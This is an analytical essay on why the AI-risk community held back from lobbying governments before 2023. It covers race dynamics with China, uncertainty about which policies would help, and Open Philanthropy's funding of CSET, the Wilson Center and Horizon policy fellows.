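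Other readers objected to Belfield's use of history. One suspected hindsight bias, since nobody in 1939 could be sure that Germany would abandon its bomb project, and a Nazi bomb would have been a catastrophe. Belfield agreed that the scientists had arguably been right to act on what they knew. Another reader pointed out that he had barely discussed mistakes in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union, which tested an atomic bomb in 1949, would need a decade to build one. Belfield replied that he had wanted to tell a cautionary tale and was not claiming that false races were more common than missed ones.

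Belfield advised finding out whether a rival was really racing before joining in. He suggested watching for top researchers who stopped publishing, tracking large amounts of computing power, and following government spending. This advice need not conflict with the FHI model, in which knowing more about rivals usually makes things worse, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed that everyone was already racing. If nobody is, finding that out could prevent a race altogether. Governments are much better placed than a university institute to collect this information, so his advice is hard to follow without their help.

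### Governments competed anyway

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, called on technology companies to work with the military on AI because of China's ambitions. Two years later a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

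Both governments could have done most of this without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. They wanted economic growth and stronger armed forces, and AI seemed likely to help with both. They competed despite the AI risk community's restraint, which weakens any claim that silence had prevented a race. The community's silence also left officials to form their ideas about AI with little pressure from anyone to consider the dangers of going too fast.

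Some evidence, however, supports the race argument. Transformer reports that American policy on chips was partly driven by worries about artificial general intelligence and the possibility that one country could use it to gain permanent dominance. It also reports that people with ties to the AI risk community worked on the chip controls. Policymakers in Washington may therefore have taken the community's ideas as a reason to stay ahead of China. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also paid for some of the think-tank work behind this policy, but the article criticizes that work, so the funding does not seem to have softened its coverage.

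Defenders of the restraint can also say that they feared a different kind of race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) distinguishes the pursuit of a general technological lead over China, which most American politicians favour, from a race to build superintelligence. A country can pay for better factories, drones and medical software without trying to build a machine that outthinks everyone. On this view, competition in 2017 was unavoidable, but louder warnings might have turned it into a race to build superintelligence, which would have been much worse.

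China's later behaviour gives that reply only limited support. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) described a Chinese strategy that put long-term development first. Transformer likewise found no mention of artificial general intelligence in the country's "AI+" plan, which aims to spread AI through industry. By then Chinese leaders had had plenty of chances to hear that advanced AI might be decisive, and they do not seem to have organised their policy around that idea. They could still change their minds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that China might feel forced to race if the American story about a race took hold.

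Sam Altman of OpenAI does seem to have tried to alarm the American government. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, he told US intelligence officials, beginning in 2017, that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said he had "heard things". An official who looked into the claim decided it was a sales pitch. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that the intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. Both articles repeat a *New Yorker* report, so they are not independent sources.

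If the story is accurate, starting a race was harder than the argument for silence implies. Altman made the most alarming claim available, that a rival was already building the technology, and the officials checked it and were not convinced. But he was asking for money, which gave them a reason to doubt him, and they might have taken the same claim more seriously from an Oxford philosopher with no financial interest.

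### Evidence that could decide it

The most useful evidence would be the internal papers behind the Chinese plan of 2017 and the American policies that followed. If they show that officials had read about superintelligence and described it as a prize, the community's ideas were already contributing to a race, and more publicity would probably have intensified it. If the papers discuss only growth, jobs and weapons, the warnings probably made little difference.

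The events after people began to warn governments openly are harder to interpret. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) records that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, the outcome the cautious had feared. But public warnings became common only a few months after ChatGPT came out, and politicians who had used it could see without being warned that AI might be powerful. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare officials who had heard detailed warnings with similar officials who had only seen the products. The case for silence would be stronger if the warned officials were keener on a national project, and weaker if they were keener on safety rules or talks with China.

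Researchers could also run an experiment in which some officials get a briefing on how powerful AI might become, and others get the same briefing with an explanation of why nobody might be able to control it. Both groups would then be asked what they would fund. Questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what people do when they face a real rival, so the internal papers should count for more.

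## Why did uncertainty about policy argue for waiting?

The AI risk community feared that governments would react to a warning with a backlash or a race. It also held back because hardly anyone could say what a minister should do, even a sensible one who fully believed the warning.

### Flynn's advice

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Carrick Flynn, 2017) advised effective altruists who wanted to work in the field. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at FHI and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year, but he wrote in a personal capacity. He separated strategy research, the study of how humanity can best get through the arrival of advanced AI, from policy implementation, which includes lobbying, government work and other ways of putting proposals into practice. He thought implementation had mostly stalled because strategy research had not got far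 enough to guide it.

He listed questions that nobody could answer with confidence, such as whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, whether a country should set up a national AI lab, and whether developers should be liable for accidents even when they had been careful. He reported a "wide consensus" in the community that people should not propose concrete policies too early.

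Which policies would help depended on other things that nobody knew. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft, pointed out that AI might improve gradually, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly from roughly its 2017 level to far beyond human ability. The field lacked what he wanted, a set of scenarios clear enough for people to say that a given policy would help in two of them but not in another.

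Flynn called this kind of work "disentanglement research", research on questions so tangled that people have not yet settled the basic concepts or methods. The name stuck, and *Disentanglement research*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, credits him with it. Flynn's model for the work was Bostrom. Flynn had tried it himself and failed, and the only way he knew to tell who would be good at it was whether they had done it before.

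So most people, even very talented ones, could do little directly for the time being. Flynn told them to study, build careers and look for influential positions, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act at short notice once the research gave them a direction. He warned that they might have very little time to act.

He did think a few recommendations were safe. Governments could fund safety research, commit themselves to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added that several governments might run joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage, another reader of the draft, also wanted to avoid an arms race, but he objected that big new projects might leak information and make AI more political. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections.

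Flynn had also heard plausible but tentative arguments that competition law and campaigns against autonomous weapons might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be helpful. People who could not rule out these conclusions were not ready to draft a bill.

The post is now labelled "(No longer endorsed)" above its summary. The label applies to the whole post and Flynn didn't explain it, so it is unclear whether he gave up the advice to wait or only thought the career tips were out of date. The post is still good evidence of what a well-placed member of the community thought the general view was in 2017.

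### The cost of a possible harm

In December 2020, Muehlhauser described the same problem from a funder's point of view. "Reduce AI risk" is too vague to guide a grant, so a funder needs intermediate goals, such as tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe. Such regulation might make a catastrophe less likely, but it might also make one more likely by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He was just as unsure about speeding up AI in general. The faster economic growth might make politics less of a fight over who gets what, but people would have less time to work out how to make AI safe and how to govern it.

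He called this "sign uncertainty", because the funder does not know whether the result will be positive or negative. It is worse than the ordinary risk that a campaign fails and wastes the money spent on it, because a campaign that succeeds in passing a harmful law does damage.

To show how much this matters, Muehlhauser compared two imaginary grants of $1 million, measuring their effects in units of social benefit:

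| | No effect | +100 units | −100 units | Average result | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chance of harm | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Some chance of harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |

Both grants have the same chance of doing a lot of good, but the riskier one averages only 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, so the possibility of harm doubles the cost of each unit. If the chance of harm rose to 30 per cent, a unit would cost $100,000, and at 40 per cent the grant would do no net good on average.

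The riskier grant in the table still does good on average. A funder would turn it down only if the same million dollars could do more good elsewhere, and Open Philanthropy usually believed that it could. The organization tried to make only grants that met a minimum benefit per dollar, although it was still deciding where to set that minimum for work on the long-term future. Muehlhauser also found sign uncertainty, or doubt about whether a grant would help or harm, more often in AI governance than in technical alignment research, so policy grants were more likely to fall below the minimum. This approach is sensible for a funder with a large budget, but less useful to a campaigner or a civil servant, who may have no better use for a week than pushing for a policy that will probably help.

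In 2020, Muehlhauser had no list of agreed intermediate goals because his team's views kept changing as it learned more. The team funded advocacy on the few points where it felt sure enough, and its other grants went to research, training and advice.

He opened the same post with an example of foundation-funded policy work that led to a law. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger of nuclear weapons going astray. Ash Carter, who co-wrote its report, presented the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff were already working on a similar idea. Nunn recalled that they built a consensus among senators within three or four weeks. The Nunn-Lugar Act provided hundreds of millions of dollars for a programme that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

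Muehlhauser said that AI was not like loose nuclear weapons, and he wanted only to show how much policy could achieve. But the comparison helps to explain the community's hesitation. Some people disliked the Nunn-Lugar programme, but the senators could be fairly sure that fewer unguarded warheads would be an improvement. Someone who warned the Senate about AI in 2020 would have had little to propose, whereas Carter could offer the senators a remedy at the same meeting as his warning.

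### How little the experts agreed on

In July 2021 Muehlhauser gave a gloomier personal view. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing intermediate goals with other veterans of the field, and there were very few goals they agreed would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because there were now more veterans. People working on pandemics from the same long-term perspective seemed to have had an easier time.

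He thought Open Philanthropy could spend heavily on a goal even if not everyone agreed with it, as long as its own staff were confident enough. But he took the disagreement as a sign that the underlying questions were very hard, and he did not claim to have the answers.

This was a problem for Flynn's plan, which relied on research to make action possible. Nearly four years later, Muehlhauser warned that several people, including him, had tried to work out which goals to pursue, and it was not clear they had got much further. He still gave career advice similar to Flynn's, that people should build credibility for an "AI crunch time", when officials and companies would make the most important decisions. If it came this century, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to fifteen years.

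Open Philanthropy then commissioned a larger study from Rethink Priorities, the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities invited 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist perspective, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals. It also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning their broad plan for getting safely through the arrival of transformative AI, and for their estimates of when such AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe.

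More than half of the people invited did not answer, and all had been chosen for their knowledge of one school of thought, so the survey could not measure what AI policy experts generally believed. At first Rethink Priorities gave the summary only to people who asked for it, and expected them to follow a policy on sharing its contents. This was odd, because the summary may have been the community's fullest list of things to ask for, and an official looking for ideas would probably never have come across it.

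In the 2023 podcast interview *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk* (Hear This Idea), Aird, whose team ran the survey, explained why the same goal could look good to one expert and bad to another. Several plans had emerged. Some people hoped for an international system to monitor AI projects and stop unsafe ones, perhaps modelled on the bodies and treaties that limit nuclear weapons. Others wanted the United States and its allies to use their power for the same purpose. Some expected the leading companies to slow down and coordinate. Others thought that one company would build an AI just capable enough to help end the danger, or that the world would get by with many overlapping safeguards.

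A goal can help one of these plans and hurt another. Aird thought that US restrictions on selling chips to China probably helped the US-led plan by keeping more of the world's AI capability in the West. They probably hurt the chances of an international agreement by raising tension, although they might also have given the US more leverage. Warning officials about AI risk could also help or hurt. The US-led plan needed a government that understood the risk, but a government that understood it poorly might rush to write the wrong practices into law before companies had found better ones.

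Some measures were useful under more than one plan. A reliable way to track advanced chips, for instance, would help the United States enforce its own rules and help inspectors check compliance with a treaty. So the experts could have looked for measures that were useful under most of the plans they took seriously, and recommended those without first agreeing on a whole strategy.

Some evidence suggests that agreement was easier on smaller questions. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support among 51 experts for precautions such as assessing a system's risks before releasing it and letting outsiders audit it. But they asked what AI companies should do, not what governments should require, and they asked in 2023, when experts had much better systems to consider than in earlier years.

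### Rules that are hard to undo

Lock-in is a separate argument for waiting, because a mistaken policy can be hard to reverse. A government can try a policy without being sure it will work if the policy is easy to drop, but when it isn't, even a fairly confident adviser has reason to hesitate. Flynn argued that a group that has just lobbied for a law will find it difficult to get the opposite law passed, and that an arms race is much easier to start than to stop.

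An early law can last because courts and legislators treat it as a precedent and other laws use its definitions. Companies that have spent money complying with it, or that profit from its exemptions, also have a reason to defend it.

American air pollution law is a good example. In 1970 Congress required federal emission limits for new power plants and other new industrial sites. Existing plants were exempt unless their owners modified them, and legislators expected the old plants to close eventually. But the exemption saved owners the cost of modern pollution controls, which gave them a reason to keep old plants running and to defend the exemption. A great deal of money then depended on what counted as "modified". In 1999 the federal government began suing utilities that it accused of rebuilding old plants and calling the work routine maintenance. The Supreme Court was still ruling on the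 definition in 2007.

In 1990, however, Congress capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including old ones, and American air became much cleaner over the whole period. The flaw in the 1970 law was harmful and lasted for decades, but having no law would almost certainly have been worse. The Nunn-Lugar programme was easier to change. According to Muehlhauser, it went through several revisions and expanded to other kinds of weapons and to countries besides Russia.

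Ideas can be harder to reverse than laws. Aird told Hear This Idea that people might come to see AI mainly as something China could misuse. They would then want their own country to build it first, and might forget that an AI built at home could also escape control. Aird considered research safer than direct action partly because of this risk, since researchers can look at their results before deciding what to publish and for whom.

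Lock-in also affects a grant's expected value. Suppose the riskier of Muehlhauser's two grants might lead to a bad law that nobody can remove, raising the harm from 100 units to 200. The grant is now worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 0, even though it is still twice as likely to do good as harm. But good laws can be hard to remove too. If the benefit also doubles, the grant is worth 40, compared with 20 without lock-in. Lock-in is therefore a reason to wait only if later laws are likely to be better than early ones, which depends on how much people learn in the meantime.

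### Policies borrowed from nuclear safety

Some people believed there were policies to ask for. In 2019 Sam Hilton wrote a paper listing policies that the British government could adopt without any international agreement. He took good practice from civil nuclear safety and asked what the equivalent would be for AI. He published the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 as unpolished notes, adding comments where he had changed his mind.

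Hilton thought that AI developers could report unexpected behaviour the way countries report nuclear accidents, which they rate on a common scale and describe to each other in detail. Because of this sharing, British engineers who found a fault in one plant soon learned that an American plant had dealt with something similar. Hilton also wanted one minister or department to be responsible for the risk from AI. Britain already assigned responsibility this way for the dangers on its national risk register, which listed anything with at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in the next five years. That threshold is low, but five years is a short period for a danger that many people expected to arrive decades later.

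Hilton's main proposal was an AI regulator similar to Britain's nuclear regulator, made up of technical experts and with broad goals for safety and ethics instead of a detailed rulebook. Each nuclear site can choose how to meet the conditions of its licence, but has to show inspectors that it does. The inspectors usually know the industry well, and about nine times out of ten a quick conversation is enough to fix a problem.

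This partly answers Karnofsky's worry about legislators writing rules before they understand the technology, because the details can change without a new law. But nuclear inspectors know what a meltdown is and what a safe reactor looks like, whereas in 2019 nobody could have told an AI company what it would have to prove about a system more capable than its designers. A regulator would have had to start with smaller dangers and learn from them.

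Hilton's comments from 2022 support both sides of the argument about waiting. In 2019 he had recommended government money for safety research, one of the few recommendations that Flynn also considered safe. By 2022 he was less keen, because he feared that government funding might make AI more powerful sooner. He had also suggested that the state help protect companies such as DeepMind from spies and hackers, but he now thought this might make a race worse. Within three years, a careful author had come to think that measures he had considered harmless might do harm. But he was still "very very keen" on regulation, provided that governments could do it well.

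Hilton challenged Muehlhauser in a 2021 comment on the post about the veterans' disagreements. He agreed that the field lacked clear goals but thought that almost nobody had tried to set any. He had seen hardly any of the usual exercises, such as listing the options or planning for several possible futures. When he asked people at GovAI, CSET, FLI and CSER about gaps in research, they repeatedly told him that this work was not happening. He had found it fairly easy to make progress himself. One of his goals was for the people in charge to be well equipped to make good decisions at a critical moment, and one policy that followed was to make clear who was responsible when armed forces bought AI.

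Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private over the years, but it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. He added that even Hilton's goal of a better-informed government lacked general support, in some cases because critics thought it would not matter very much, not because they thought it would do harm.

That answer weakens Hilton's claim that nobody had tried, but it is not a strong defence of waiting. Outsiders cannot check or improve private work, and people who know government well may never see it. If some critics rejected a goal because they thought it was unimportant, their reason was not uncertainty about whether it would do good or harm. Aird's remarks to Hear This Idea two years later also lend some support to Hilton's point about neglect. His team was only then collecting concrete policies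 for the US government in one database, and he found it "kind of weird" that nobody had done so before.

### Was waiting any safer?

A forum user called klevanoff, in *All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*, had questioned the consensus as soon as Flynn described it. klevanoff argued that some of the questions might never have a clear answer, however long people studied them, and that meanwhile others would make policy and those who took part early would gain influence. China had just published its national plan, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. If people worried about safety kept quiet, officials might first hear about AI from people who saw it mainly as a source of military advantage. klevanoff also thought early mistakes could be useful if they were reversible, because people would learn from them while the stakes were lower.

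Another reader doubted that clever people could untangle the questions from outside government. The reader wrote that if ten of them tried to work out from first principles how the medical profession operated, someone with years of experience could refute their theories in minutes. Flynn's advice to take government jobs partly addressed this objection, and by 2021 Muehlhauser was telling most would-be strategists to work in a government or a leading AI company first. On that view, contact with governments was one way to learn what to ask them for.

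Uncertainty about policy is not enough to justify waiting, because someone who can't tell whether tighter regulation would do good or harm can't tell whether the lack of it does good or harm either. A person who wants to wait also needs to believe that they will learn something useful before it is too late, or that they have a better use for their time and money.

Muehlhauser's riskier grant is worth 20 units on average. If the funder could wait for research to reveal whether the policy would be harmful, it would avoid the 20 per cent chance of harm, and the grant's average value would rise to 40. Waiting would then be better unless the delay destroyed more than half of that value.

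If the research has only one chance in four of giving an answer, and the funder will make the grant even without one, waiting is worth a quarter of 40 plus three quarters of 20, which is 25. If the delay destroys more than a fifth of that value, the funder should act at once. These odds are invented, but Muehlhauser's account of several years of research that produced little suggests that the chance was not high.

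Some policies also take so long that waiting for clarity would rule them out. Aird thought a treaty was less likely to work than cooperation among companies, but that people should start on it sooner because nobody could rush it at the end. If it later looked hopeless, they could stop. He disagreed strongly with people who heard that the strategy was unclear and concluded that there was nothing to do. Almost any action could plausibly turn out badly, and he wanted people to weigh those risks, consult others and be most careful with steps they could not reverse.

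Governments can also prepare without deciding what the final rules should be. *Radical Optionality* argues that they should build strong regulators, give them flexible powers and make sure they can get the information they need. Hilton's regulator was similar in many ways. Such preparations carry some risk, since a new agency can misuse its powers or come under the influence of the industry it oversees. But they depend much less on knowing how AI will develop.

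Later advocates proposed policies while they were still uncertain. Muehlhauser (2023) called his proposals tentative in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. *Early US policy priorities for AGI* describes only a few specific policies that its authors are entirely comfortable with, including a congressional committee on AGI and a register of advanced chips. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, began from "substantial uncertainty" about how fast AI would improve and how dangerous it would be, and concluded that the government should start preparing.

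## What did they build instead of lobbying?

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy funded people and institutions that could advise governments later. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that when the organization began working on AI in 2015, there were few obvious ways to improve the outcome, and its staff could not tell whether a policy such as tighter regulation would help. So they funded academic research, institutions to study possible policies, and training for people who wanted to work on the problem, and they let grantees follow their own ideas.

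This account seems fairly reliable because Muehlhauser described similar priorities in 2020, although funders looking back after ten years can make a strategy seem tidier than it was. He also said openly that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund "practice and influence", meaning getting companies and governments to adopt good ideas.

### Where the money went

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for AI governance. It made one in 2015 and 17 in 2020. He guessed that 22 went almost entirely to governance. The others, such as the grants to FHI and OpenAI, also funded different work.

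Many of the recipients were foreign policy organisations with no history of concern about AI escaping human control. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, received four grants, two for work by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig and two for the researcher Paul Scharre. Other grants went to the RAND Corporation, the World Economic Forum and the Wilson Center, a policy forum in Washington.

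One grant was far larger than the rest. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to launch CSET. By the University of Oxford's count, that was almost half of what the funder had committed to AI risk by about 2020. Grant records from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures give these sums for work in Washington:

| Project | Award | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, launch | January 2019 | $55 million over five years |
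| CSET, general support | January 2021 | $8 million |
| CSET, general support | August 2021 | $38.9 million over three years |
| Wilson Center, AI seminars | 2018 | $400,000 over two years |
| Wilson Center, renewal | February 2020 | $368,440 over two years |
| Wilson Center, extra seminars | 2020 | $496,540 |
| Wilson Center, training programme | January 2022 | $2 million over two years |
| Technology Policy Fellowship, first cohort | 2022 | $2.9 million |

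The two funders described the first Wilson Center grant differently. Good Ventures wrote that the seminars could "help raise the salience of AI policy" among Washington policymakers, while Open Philanthropy wrote that they could help inform policy discussions. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 about drawing attention to AI, but organisers have much more control over what people hear at a seminar than in a newspaper article. By 2022 the Wilson Center was teaching congressional staff directly. According to Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*, the aim was to give policymakers more access to technical expertise.

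### The case for CSET

Open Philanthropy explained the $55 million in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Its staff expected more frequent demands for government action on AI as the technology improved. Spending decisions and regulations could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019, so they wanted officials to have good advisers by then.

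They also trusted the founder, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and people Open Philanthropy consulted in defence and intelligence thought well of him. His team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied AI in Beijing.

Open Philanthropy's staff still thought that heavy government involvement in AI, "and especially regulation", might be premature and harmful. They admitted that CSET could hasten such involvement by drawing attention to AI and security, but they funded it partly because they believed it shared their caution. Karnofsky's fear in 2016 therefore did not stop Open Philanthropy from approaching the American government, but it did influence the choice of who would do so.

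They also worried about what officials already believed. In *Technology Roulette*, a report for CNAS, Danzig had argued that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A country can have the best technology and still suffer an accident, or get into an unintended war because of the way many separate systems and plans interact. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report and agreed with it. Its staff thought a single-minded effort to stay ahead could make the worst risks of AI much worse, and they hoped CSET would help officials see this.

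Open Philanthropy wrote that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. He joined the Biden administration in 2021, and that August Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million.

### Dafoe's theory of impact

Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2020) gave the fullest argument for building expertise before anyone knew how governments would use it. Dafoe directed GovAI, which Open Philanthropy also funded.

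Dafoe reasoned that a company head, a general, a diplomat or someone else would at some point make a very important decision about AI. He thought researchers could already produce "assets" that would help that person decide well. Some of these assets are written answers, and others are experts who understand the problem, have a good reputation and know the right people.

Funders often judge research by its written answers alone, an approach Dafoe called the "product model". It suits projects such as developing a vaccine, where everyone knows what the result should be. For AI governance he preferred a "field-building model", and estimated that perhaps 80 per cent of the research's value came from things other than the written product. On this view, a paper on competition law can be worth funding even if nobody uses its conclusions, because the person who wrote it may be advising a regulator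 ten years later, when AI companies ask for permission to cooperate on safety.

Dafoe concluded that any plan for controlling AI internationally would almost certainly fail if written many years in advance, though people who tried to write one would still learn things they could use "when the time comes". His main example was nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped Szilárd see the need for global control. But the attempt to agree on such control in 1945 and 1946 depended on matters Wells could not have predicted, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the characters of Truman and Stalin.

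He also wanted researchers to study more than superintelligence. AI might arrive as a large collection of narrower systems, or spread through the economy as electricity did, and either could lead to disaster without one machine taking over. For instance, better sensors and cyberweapons might make nuclear war more likely even if no developer had been careless. This helps explain why GovAI worked on varied topics in 2020, including China, competition law, companies' patent strategies and the "Windfall Clause", a proposal for AI companies to promise to share extremely large profits.

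Dafoe's argument suits a field with few experts and very uncertain problems, but it makes failure hard to detect. An institute that has influenced no decisions can always reply that it is building assets for later ones. Dafoe still wanted funders to look for good research, which they can judge, but excellent papers don't prove that their authors will have any influence in a crisis. Campos and Schiff describe a similar difficulty for the whole field in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Funders cannot learn from past AI catastrophes, so they have to rely on indirect signs of success, which people with different views of the future read differently.

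Dafoe also did not say how anyone would know that the time had come. His nuclear example is only partly encouraging. The Americans had brilliant experts available in 1946 who produced a serious plan, but the negotiator presented it badly and no agreement followed.

### From career advice to congressional offices

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published in 2017, told readers to put research ahead of advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to promote. He expected advocacy to become important later. He estimated that less than 10 per cent of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, and he treated jobs on nearer problems, such as driverless cars, mainly as a way to gain skills and credibility.

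Brundage told readers who wanted to put policies into practice to aim for "the most influential and relevant position possible" in a government or a major AI company, and to take opportunities as they arose. They did not yet have to know which policies they would support once they got there.

80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) recommended that a "significant number" of people become experts in American policy on advanced AI. The organisation believed governments could either help cause a race that undermined safety or prevent one, and saw room for hundreds of people in this work.

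Open Philanthropy then began paying for policy jobs. In 2021 it advertised a Technology Policy Fellowship that would train people in AI or biotechnology policy and place them in Congress, the executive branch or a think tank for six or twelve months. The first fellows started in 2022. That year the consultants who ran the programme set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which took it over.

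American law allows a non-profit to pay the salary of someone who works in a congressional office or a federal agency. In a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) found current or former Horizon fellows in the defence, homeland security and state departments. Three senators who were leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow on their staff, working on AI or biosecurity.

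Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge was recommending Horizon to donors, and people who apply for a policy fellowship probably want a policy career anyway. Even so, the programme clearly achieved one of its funders' aims, which was to put people with technical knowledge close to officials and keep them there.

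### What did officials hear?

These people reached officials but did not necessarily talk to them about catastrophe. CSET's early publications dealt largely with AI talent, data, semiconductors and China. When CSET opened, Georgetown University described its job as analysing the national security implications of new technologies. 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Toner by comparing machine learning to electricity, which had allowed commanders to communicate quickly with distant units. An official could find all of this useful without considering that an AI system might escape human control.

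This work did include some of the concern about safety, in a milder form. In 2019 the Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million to study AI and cybersecurity. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, the four initial topics were an introduction to the field, attack, defence, and the risk of accidents. Open Philanthropy also paid for reports on how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will work properly. Military leaders have good reason to care about that, whatever they think about human extinction.

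British committees also responded to warnings with modest proposals. After Cotton-Barratt gave evidence, the House of Commons committee recommended a permanent commission on AI to advise the government on any regulation needed to limit the technology's progress. After Bostrom gave evidence, the House of Lords committee recommended that applicants for AI research grants show they had thought about misuse. It also recommended more funding for doctoral students in AI, which would probably speed the technology up. Oxford claimed credit for all three recommendations, but the committees heard from many witnesses and might have made them anyway.

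The American export controls of October 2022 are a harder test. The Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips for AI and supercomputers, and of the equipment used to make advanced chips. It said China used such technology to build weapons, improve military decisions and abuse human rights. People in the AI risk community shared some of those fears, but the department did not present the controls as a way to stop anyone, including American companies, from losing control of an AI system.

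CSET's researchers had argued since 2019 that the United States and its allies dominated the market for chipmaking equipment and should use that advantage. One of them, Flynn, had reported a consensus in 2017 against proposing concrete policies too early. But at CSET in 2020 he recommended export controls on the equipment, a policy that American officials who worried about China could easily support.

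None of this proves that CSET caused the controls. The American government had already restricted chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei, so it did not need a think tank to suggest the idea. Matheny oversaw policy on technology and national security at the White House, but he left to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the announcement. The best evidence of influence is Transformer's report linking the controls to people with ties to the community and to fears about artificial general intelligence. If that is right, the officials had accepted the community's belief that AI could become immensely powerful, but there is much less sign that they had accepted its warning that the winner of a race might not be able to control what it had built.

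Someone who feared a catastrophe could still have supported the controls, because in the FHI race model the leading team can do more safety work when it is further ahead. But the controls might also have made China and the United States more hostile to each other, which could make the race more dangerous despite the bigger lead. As an invented example, suppose the controls increased the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety level would fall from 0.6 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 40 to 60 per cent.

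The programme therefore seems to have strengthened the language of competition more than it spread concern about catastrophe, at least in this case. The funder's language changed too. In 2019 its staff criticised officials for focusing on technological superiority, and in 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that it was "very important" for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. The two positions are compatible, since a country can try to stay ahead and still take care. But Open Philanthropy had hoped CSET would correct the emphasis on staying ahead, and the export controls suggest that emphasis was as strong as ever in 2022.

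### Was the influence hidden?

Bordelon portrayed the fellows and think tanks as part of one network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Fortune (2023) went further and called the influence covert.

Some critics objected to the message. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic, which both had ties to Open Philanthropy, because few other companies could afford to comply. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for the most powerful systems would impose extra costs on the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He also denied that money was the motive. Dustin Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, promised to put any returns into his philanthropic work.

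Other critics objected to the method. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought it was a conflict of interest for fellows to work on subjects where their funder wanted particular policies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the money came from.

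Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or select people for their views on long-term risk, and that the fellows disagreed about such risk. CSET and RAND said their funders did not control their conclusions, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions on policy. Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were working as its consultants.

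Bordelon found a document from August 2022 that made the denials about selection less convincing. In it, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also promised ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview, so this was far from a test of belief, but it suggests that the organisers cared about what candidates thought.

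Most of the programme was too open to be called covert. Open Philanthropy announced its grants on its website, Muehlhauser published a list of them, and anyone could read the advertisement for the fellowship. The funding was harder to trace once Horizon was involved. Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since its first grant, and Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's budget came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

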